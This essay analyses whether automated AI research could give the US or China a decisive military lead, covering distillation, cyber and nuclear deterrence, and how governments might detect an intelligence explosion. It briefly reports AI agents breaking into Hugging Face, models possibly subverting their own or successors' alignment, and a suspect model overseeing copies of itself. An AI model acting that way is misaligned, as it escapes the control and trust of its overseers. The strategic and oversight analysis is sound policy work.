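Armed forces have experience with disloyal people, who pose a problem similar to misaligned AI. They vet recruits, limit access to secrets, require two people for the most dangerous actions and keep records for investigators. AI companies can and should use all of these methods. But a counterintelligence officer can spend months investigating a suspected spy, while a suspect AI model could train its replacement in that time. The model investigating it might also be a copy of it.

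Defense ministries usually don't run the AI laboratories. A commander can restrict a model or refuse to use it, but by the time he receives it, the laboratory has already decided which earlier models would write its training data and which would check the results. A ministry would need a contract or a law to have a say in those decisions.

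## Would a research lead become a decisive advantage?

A government that kept full control of its AI would still have to turn it into power over other states. For a lead in AI research to be decisive, it has to become a gap in what the two sides' AI can do, the gap has to produce a military effect, and that effect has to be strong enough to make a nuclear-armed rival give in. Most writers argue for one of these steps and assume the others.

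### From a research lead to a capability gap

Suppose an American company fully automates its AI research three months before any Chinese company, and automation makes progress ten times as fast as today. By the time a Chinese company automates its own research, the American one has made as much progress as would take 3 × 10 = 30 months at today's pace. That is roughly the difference between the AI of late 2026 and the AI of mid-2024, which wrote very little of Anthropic's code.

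If the Chinese company then also speeds up tenfold, the gap stays at 30 months of progress but only three months on the calendar, so the follower's AI can do in April what the leader's could do in January. For a weapon that takes five years to build, this is a small advantage, because a follower that builds at the same speed gets an equally good version three months after the leader. The lead matters much more if the leader can use those three months to stop the follower from catching up.

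The tenfold pace is an assumption. At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the present rate. If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, the pace keeps rising, and a three-month lead represents more and more progress.

### What the follower recovers by copying

A follower can close part of the gap through distillation, or training its model on a stronger model's outputs. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this and several similar projects. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can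 be reused many times.

But a follower can only distill models it can query. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for two months, even perfect, instant copying can't give the follower the leader's last two months of progress. The table shows the remaining gap, in months of progress at today's pace, for a leader that starts three months ahead.

| | Today's pace | Twice today's pace | Ten times today's pace |
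|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Perfect copying, release after two months | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Perfect copying, release after two weeks | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

Automated research would therefore give a leader more reason to withhold its best models. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to do this. A spy could get around the delay by stealing the model, so the leader would also need much better security.

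### The dispute over distillation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' AI strategy and say that it significantly shortens their development times. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hide their identity, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

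Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Billions of tokens is also a small amount compared with the trillions used to train a leading model from scratch. That scale is consistent with the Chinese companies building their own models and using American outputs to teach them particular skills, such as coding and step-by-step reasoning.

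China's replies don't fit together well. After the advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also claimed that month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

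The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cutting off access could widen the US lead if the official is right, but if the other two are right, Chinese companies would lose some time and keep improving. Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. That is probably true of distillation alone, but China only has to stay close behind to prevent a decisive US lead.

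In November, the US government and American AI companies moved to block China's access to smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs all at once, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. This is a partial test of whether cutting off access widens the gap with China, but if the gap does widen in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the three measures mattered most.

### How far behind China is

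Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to more than a year, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed" (reported in Business Today, 2026). Stanford's conclusion relies partly on a 2.7% difference on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. People can like two models' answers almost equally even if one model is much better at long research projects, so Epoch's figure is more useful here.

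More recent estimates also differ. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days but trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from a range of three to six. These comparisons mostly cover released models, and a comparison of the best internal models could look quite different.

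The gap in computing power is larger and easier to measure. The United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US takes over 70% of the world's AI computing power, widening its gap with China") (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on slower chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading chip designer. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data center has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

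Chips limit what China could gain from theft. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's most advanced AI computing capacity. If Chinese spies stole a finished automated researcher, China could run about one copy for every seven or eight that American chips could run. Delaney notes that this could leave China uncompetitive even with the same models. However, American companies divide the American total and use much of it to serve customers. If a single Chinese project pooled the country's chips, the gap between it and any one American company would be smaller than the gap between the two countries.

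A leader that automated its research first could therefore plausibly open a large gap, if it had most of the chips and kept its best models private. Takeoff modelers have real arguments for this, but most of them then assume that the gap would bring a military advantage. Some defense writers assume this too. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (War on the Rocks), Elbaum (2026) calls military predominance "a derivative of AI model supremacy", although he adds that armed forces also have to integrate, test and deploy the models. He wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside AI companies and get exclusive access to breakthrough models before their public release, which would give the military a head start that distillation couldn't remove.

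Copying already happens in military work. Chinese military researchers have trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which covers a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents.

### Cyber operations as the nearest test

Hacking is the most likely source of a quick military effect because it needs almost no hardware. It is the faster of the two routes to dominance that Aschenbrenner describes. RAND's Mitre and Predd also imagine a cyber wonder weapon, a "splendid first cyber strike".

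In the ChinaTalk interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, about his 2025 paper on AI and cybersecurity, the former Navy secretary says that the first mover gets an advantage that is "significant but perishable". A country that moves first can repair its own software before anyone attacks it, and can hide ways into an opponent's systems to use as a deterrent. But Danzig doesn't expect AI to end the contest, because he expects it to be one more form of armament that keeps evolving. He warns the Pentagon against waiting for an AGI that suddenly changes everything, because AI is already changing cybersecurity and improves unevenly.

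Danzig's two uses of an early lead, fixing software flaws and exploiting them, conflict because rival countries run much of the same software. If the leader reports a flaw to the manufacturer, the repair protects the rival too. If the leader keeps the flaw secret for an attack, its own networks stay exposed until someone else finds it.

Danzig also assumes that the opponent catches up before the leader finds another advantage. Suppose each advantage lasts three months before the opponent repairs the flaw. A leader that finds one a year has no advantage for nine months, while one that finds a new advantage every month always has about three. Faster research could therefore turn a series of temporary advantages into a lasting one.

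Cyberattacks have rarely been decisive so far. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive, but cyberattacks played only a modest role. CNAS (2025) attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated attack takes. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that states have mostly used cyber weapons for tactical purposes because attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. He thinks AI will change all three but will help most with the shortage of experts.

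That would allow many more attacks, but a splendid first strike depends heavily on predicting what each attack will do. An attacker that has to disable 50 separate systems at once, with a 98% chance of success against each, has about a 36% chance of disabling them all. AI could improve the odds against each system by simulating it, but only if the attacker knows how the system is built. Defenders will have AI too. Chan and colleagues point out that attack and defense in cyberspace are both largely digital, so both could move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other.

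Public evidence is a poor guide to which side would gain the advantage. Attackers exploit only a small share of the software flaws that become public, but a first strike would rely on flaws that intelligence services had found and kept secret. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that powerful new models have left the United States little time to fix the weaknesses in its defenses. How much time it has depends on when China gets similar models.

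The American lead in hacking may be larger than the lead in AI generally. In July, UK and US government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, partly on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack. The official account is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, that training did not give Kimi K3 the hacking skill of the American models. One explanation is that a company can make its model refuse dangerous cyber questions, so a rival training on the model's outputs has no answers to those questions to copy.

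But this is one model in a preliminary test, and the Chinese state may have better systems that it doesn't release. CSIS finds that, by most assessments, China will match the leading cyber models within slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Basic hacking ability is spreading even faster. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI agents of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A year's lead would be long enough for a cyber campaign, though short for a weapons program. No state is publicly known to have used such a lead to try to disable another great power's armed forces, so the 2026 record can't show whether this is possible.

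### What it would take to defeat a nuclear deterrent

Disabling a rival's networks would not by itself make it surrender. To compel a nuclear-armed state, the leading state would have to threaten its second-strike capability, meaning the forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. As described earlier, Fearon objects that the attacker would have to find nearly all of these forces at once and could never rehearse the attack.

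The table shows the main tasks and how much of each depends on software. It draws on Aschenbrenner's account of how the leader might win, on Delaney, and on an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point.

| Task | What better AI could do | What the leader would have to build | How the rival could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Detect faint wakes and temperature changes in sensor data | Sensors and underwater drones across large areas of ocean | Release underwater drones that imitate submarines |
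| Find mobile missiles | Watch satellite images continuously and predict movements | More satellites, or drones that can get close | Use decoys and insert fake images into the satellite feed |
| Stop missiles in flight | Track and aim better | Very large numbers of interceptors | Add warheads and decoys |
| Disable command | Find flaws in software | Very little, if the system is connected to a network | Disconnect it, or arrange for launch without orders |

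Three of the four tasks need a lot of hardware, so the fielding times discussed earlier apply to them. A lead measured in months is too short to finish that work unless AI also makes factories much faster, as Aschenbrenner expects. The rival would probably also notice thousands of new interceptors.

These systems have to meet a very high standard. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads, the leader destroys 95% of them before launch, and its defenses stop 90% of the remaining 30. On average, three still arrive. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none arrives is only about 5%. That chance would rise to about 94% if the attack and the defenses each worked 99% of the time. In practice, the failures would come in clusters, since one missed submarine carries many warheads.

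Defeating a nuclear deterrent is therefore possible in principle, and much better AI could matter a great deal. But the leader would have to risk its cities on the two 99% figures without ever testing them against the rival's real forces, and the rival would be trying to make them wrong.

Attacking command systems looks cheaper because it needs little hardware, but Delaney notes that a state can cut these systems off from outside networks. He thinks other methods, such as tiny drones that jam launch mechanisms, would probably leave dozens of usable warheads. There are also many systems to attack, with more than 250 in the American nuclear command network alone, by the Modern War Institute essay's estimate.

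An attack on a state's nuclear command system could trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for passing launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. More states might make such arrangements if they feared a rival's AI. Those states would then be harder to disarm, and accidents would be more likely.

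The Modern War Institute essay concludes that advanced AI would speed up and distort nuclear deterrence but not erase it. It describes a long contest between hiders and finders in which AI helps both, so any decisive lead might be "fleeting and hard to assess in real time". It quotes Edward Geist, who thinks it far from obvious what would follow in a world dominated by deception. The essay suggests that uncertainty about the nuclear balance could drive an arms race but could also discourage a first strike, because an attacker could never be sure it had found the real submarines.

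This is a good argument about two rivals whose AI improves at similar speeds. It is weaker if the finder is 30 months of progress ahead, because the hider would be designing decoys with much worse AI than the finder's. The essay accepts that a wonder weapon is possible but doesn't analyze such a mismatch. Nuclear specialists thus tend to argue carefully about whether better AI could defeat a nuclear arsenal, while assuming that nobody gets very far ahead in AI. Aschenbrenner instead argues in detail for a large lead in AI, then lists ways it might defeat a nuclear arsenal, with little on how the rival would respond.

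### Power short of compulsion

Delaney separates a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A state with a decisive advantage is almost certain to achieve its aims against any adversary, and a state with an overwhelming advantage can also do so with almost no harm to itself. If a few dozen enemy warheads survive, the leading state might win the war but still lose several cities. Few governments would accept such losses unless their survival was at stake, and the rival would know this, so the leading state's threats to fight would not be very believable.

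A leader could still gain a great deal without challenging the rival's nuclear forces. It could read the rival's messages, win export markets, build larger conventional forces and offer weaker countries better AI. The rival could hardly threaten nuclear war over any one of these losses. Over ten years they might add up to a large shift in power, but the rival could use that time to copy the leader, bargain and rearm. On present evidence, a research lead is more likely to bring this kind of first-mover advantage than the power to dictate terms. A fast takeoff that also sped up manufacturing would make that power much more plausible.

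A government might not work through these steps before it acts. If it believes, even wrongly, that a rival's three-month research lead will end in its own disarmament, it has the motive for preventive attack described earlier. Delaney thinks China probably would expect to lose nearly all its power, although he also thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to tone down claims that AI will produce wonder weapons, because such claims could worsen a nuclear competition with Russia and China that the United States may no longer have the money or industry to dominate.

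## Would governments see it coming?

Every strategy described so far (racing, sabotage, negotiation and preparation) requires a government to learn in time that AI research has begun to speed itself up, whether in its own country's companies or in a rival's.

Intelligence services are best at watching things that are large, hot or slow to build. Satellites can detect a missile's exhaust and photograph a shipyard during the years it takes to build a submarine. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that an enrichment plant needs. Data centers are also large and hot, but a photograph doesn't show what the chips are doing. The leading AI companies already use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. If one of them moved another fifth of its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers,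 satellite photographs wouldn't show the change.

### Why experts read the same data differently

In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half, closed-door workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Its co-authors are an unusual mix of people from the defense and takeoff communities, including a former office director at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and one of the writers of *AI 2027*.

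The participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was. They often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and each gain helps it overcome the next obstacle.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over the research, but discoveries become too hard to find and progress levels off.
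- **Amdahl's law:** AI never learns some of the tasks, and those tasks hold back everything else. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
- **Expanding pie:** As AI takes over old tasks, people keep finding new ones that only they can do.

Early on, these views can predict the same numbers. Suppose AI does half of a company's research work, ten times as fast as people would. The work then takes 55% of the time it used to, so research runs about 1.8 times as fast. Measuring that speedup today is consistent with both a forecast that AI will take over 99% of the work, which would raise the speedup to about 9 times, and a forecast that AI will get stuck at 60%, which would raise it to about 2.2 times.

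Both camps can also explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, skeptics saw a basic limit, while believers in fast progress blamed poor software tools that would soon improve. When AI automates more tasks, believers see AI speeding up its own development, while skeptics reply that it is only finishing tasks that are easy to describe and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

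A government that obtained everything a company knows might still not know whether an intelligence explosion was coming. METR staff who studied Anthropic's internal records in 2026 found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it into an overall picture.

### What to measure, and who can see it

The workshop proposed three kinds of indicator: measures of general ability, benchmarks for research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. The first two can give earlier warning, because AI can do a task before a company relies on it, but the tests rarely resemble real work. Signs inside companies reflect real work more closely but appear later.

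The proposed benchmarks cover four levels of research work, rising from engineering to conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and directing a research program. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Evidence about the highest level might appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves through the lower ones.

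AI models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its latest model could automate research, because its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought, on the evidence it had, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

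Four of the signs inside companies bear most directly on takeoff models.

The share of research that AI does is the easiest measure for outsiders to follow, because Anthropic publishes figures on it. Nolan (2026) reports that the company's engineers also ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. Chan and colleagues quote statements from OpenAI and Google that describe heavy use of AI but give no figures, so outsiders can't use them to compare the three companies. Companies may also choose figures that impress investors.

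The split of computing power between experiments and AI labor would help modelers estimate r, the returns to research effort. A company that gives a growing share of its chips to automated researchers presumably finds them worth the computing power. Toner and colleagues would also like to know how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, because this would show how far managers trust the AI's judgment. At present, few people outside the companies can see these figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

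The pace of efficiency gains is the closest thing to a direct measure of a takeoff. A company can track how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed level of error. If that amount halves, the software has become twice as efficient. METR saw estimates of this progress at Anthropic, but the public did not. In November, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Calculating efficiency from perplexity also requires knowing how much computing power went into each model.

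Outsiders therefore have to infer the pace from finished models, which can be slow. IFP notes that in August 2026, Anthropic's own tests showed a recent speed-up in AI progress, but Epoch AI's independent tests did not. The results can both be right, since Anthropic is only one of several companies. But METR later dated the faster growth at Anthropic to about October 2025, so an intelligence analyst who relied on Epoch AI's public tests would have missed about ten months of it.

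Companies know the gap between their internal and public models and could easily report it, and the US government learns something about it from a 30-day early-access program. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because a company might hold a model back to speed up its own research or because it fears misuse. The US government, for example, restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos.

Few laws require companies to report any of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP finds that neither law requires anything specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two bills before Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and the AI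 Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that, unprompted, show they can materially accelerate AI research.

Workshop participants with government experience spoke well of what companies tell agencies informally, and Toner and colleagues warn that stricter rules could backfire by giving company lawyers more say over what to share. IFP would keep the sharing of data about research trends voluntary, while Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring it in a standard form. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report from November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from transparency. Voluntary sharing would probably be least reliable during an intelligence explosion, because a company's research data would then be worth more to its competitors than ever.

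### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting evaluators watch earlier stages. Six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims under older terms that let the company veto the whole text, although it removed nothing.

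Embedded evaluators can correct a company's public statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. An official who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the company's own analysis justified.

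OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they are meant to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is different from measuring how fast research is going. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for models that try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, but Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work.

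Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it doesn't meet that promise. NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, also found it much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

There is no public sign that the redacted evidence from either company reaches defense or intelligence agencies. If it doesn't, the Pentagon has only the public reports, which the Chinese defense ministry can also read. The government's main channel to the companies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models in voluntary partnerships with them. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, with a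 budget of at least $84 million a year. Toner and colleagues point out that the government could also demand private disclosure under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act.

### A warning from the people doing the work

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures from these companies, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman said had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

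CSET's workshop considered researchers' impressions a valuable indicator that is easy to collect, so a letter from more than 1,300 employees is itself evidence. But the signatories wanted a particular policy, and the letter did not specifically justify its claims, so IFP assessed three of those claims separately.

The claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research has the most support. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The date of full automation is less certain. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028 or earlier, while a simple forecast from METR is that AI will do over 99% of research tasks by 2032. The other two claims, that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, rest more on qualitative arguments,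 though IFP thinks the risks are serious enough to prepare for.

IFP also finds "pacing" vague. It proposes that governments and companies agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips toward safety work, defenses and ordinary uses of AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. This is more practical than a general call to slow down, but a threshold works only if outsiders, including competitors, can tell when a company has crossed it. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that companies and countries would have to pace themselves together, so each would need a way to verify that the others were keeping to the agreement.

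### Watching a rival state

The United States can't count on China to admit evaluators to its AI companies. IFP recommends that the NSA, CIA and FBI spy more on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and chip companies, and organize this work to produce early warnings. It also wants the agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensing and supply-chain records to track where rivals keep large numbers of chips, much as they track material for nuclear weapons.

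Chips are a less reliable clue to a hidden AI project than uranium is to a hidden bomb program. A bomb needs a certain amount of nuclear material, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. A project that needs a 100-megawatt data center this year might need only a 10-megawatt one next year, which would be much easier to hide.

If both governments wanted to be watched, they could use better methods. Inspectors could measure a data center's power use to infer what kind of work it is doing without seeing the work itself. This may be least useful for automated research, because an AI system writing research code and one answering customers both run a trained model, so their power use could look much alike. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the data center's jobs. Or they could have a trusted AI system examine secret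 records and report only whether the operator broke the agreement, then erase the system's memory.

Random checks can catch violations even if inspectors check only a small share of jobs. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs a day, 50 of which break the agreement, and inspectors rerun 1% of the jobs and recognize any violation they see. They have about a 40% chance of catching at least one violation in a day, and a 97% chance in a week. But random checks can't find a secret data center, so IFP thinks inspections would still need spies to look for undeclared sites.

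None of these methods is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP proposes that DARPA build prototypes, as its predecessor did with Project Vela, which developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. IFP also suggests using the US-China dialogue announced in September to discuss which methods each side would accept. Vela is an encouraging precedent, but its target was easier to detect because a nuclear explosion produces a flash, radiation and shock waves.

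### False alarms

A warning system is dangerous if it misses an intelligence explosion or reports one that isn't happening. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any month that a rival sets off an intelligence explosion, and that an intelligence service catches 90% of real cases but raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, it would correctly report about 9 explosions and wrongly report about 50, so any one alarm would have only about a 15% chance of being right.

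If a second, equally good source agreed with the first, the chance would rise to about 77%, provided their errors were independent. The errors of two analysts studying the same satellite photographs would not be. MAIM is particularly exposed to this problem because it depends on states noticing a dangerous project. In the earlier example, where sabotage carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, a state had to be about 59% sure that its rival would come to dominate it before sabotage made sense. A single alarm would leave the state far less sure than that, even if every real explosion led to domination.

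A false warning about AI research could go uncorrected for months, whereas a false missile warning is usually recognized within the hour, when no missiles arrive. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service working from photographs and intercepted messages would be far less certain, and its government might have to decide sooner.

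### Whether secrecy helps

Secrecy can make this situation safer as well as more dangerous. Anthropic's redactions protect its lead, but they may also give governments more time, because publishing a method could let more companies speed up. Secrecy might also discourage an attack, because a saboteur may not know which of a dozen data centers does the important research. The Modern War Institute essay made a similar argument about hidden nuclear forces.

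A government that can't see what a rival is doing may assume the worst, which is why Sarah Kreps favors a more open race. Corporate secrecy also hides companies' work from their own government's officials, and no theory of deterrence recommends that.

Companies could avoid much of this conflict by keeping their methods secret but publishing how fast they are progressing. METR's November report did roughly that. Toner and colleagues suggest giving the government detailed information and the public general information. IFP adds that most leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing those would change little. Chan and colleagues want countries to develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators.

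Publishing the pace of AI research reassures a rival only when progress is ordinary. Suppose a rival puts the chance of an American intelligence explosion at 30%. Figures showing normal progress might lower its estimate to 5%, but figures showing an explosion might raise it to 90% and give the rival a reason to attack. A government that expected this would be tempted to stop publishing as soon as progress sped up, and the rival would then take a missing report as a sign of an explosion. Both sides would therefore have to commit to publishing before either knew what the figures would show.
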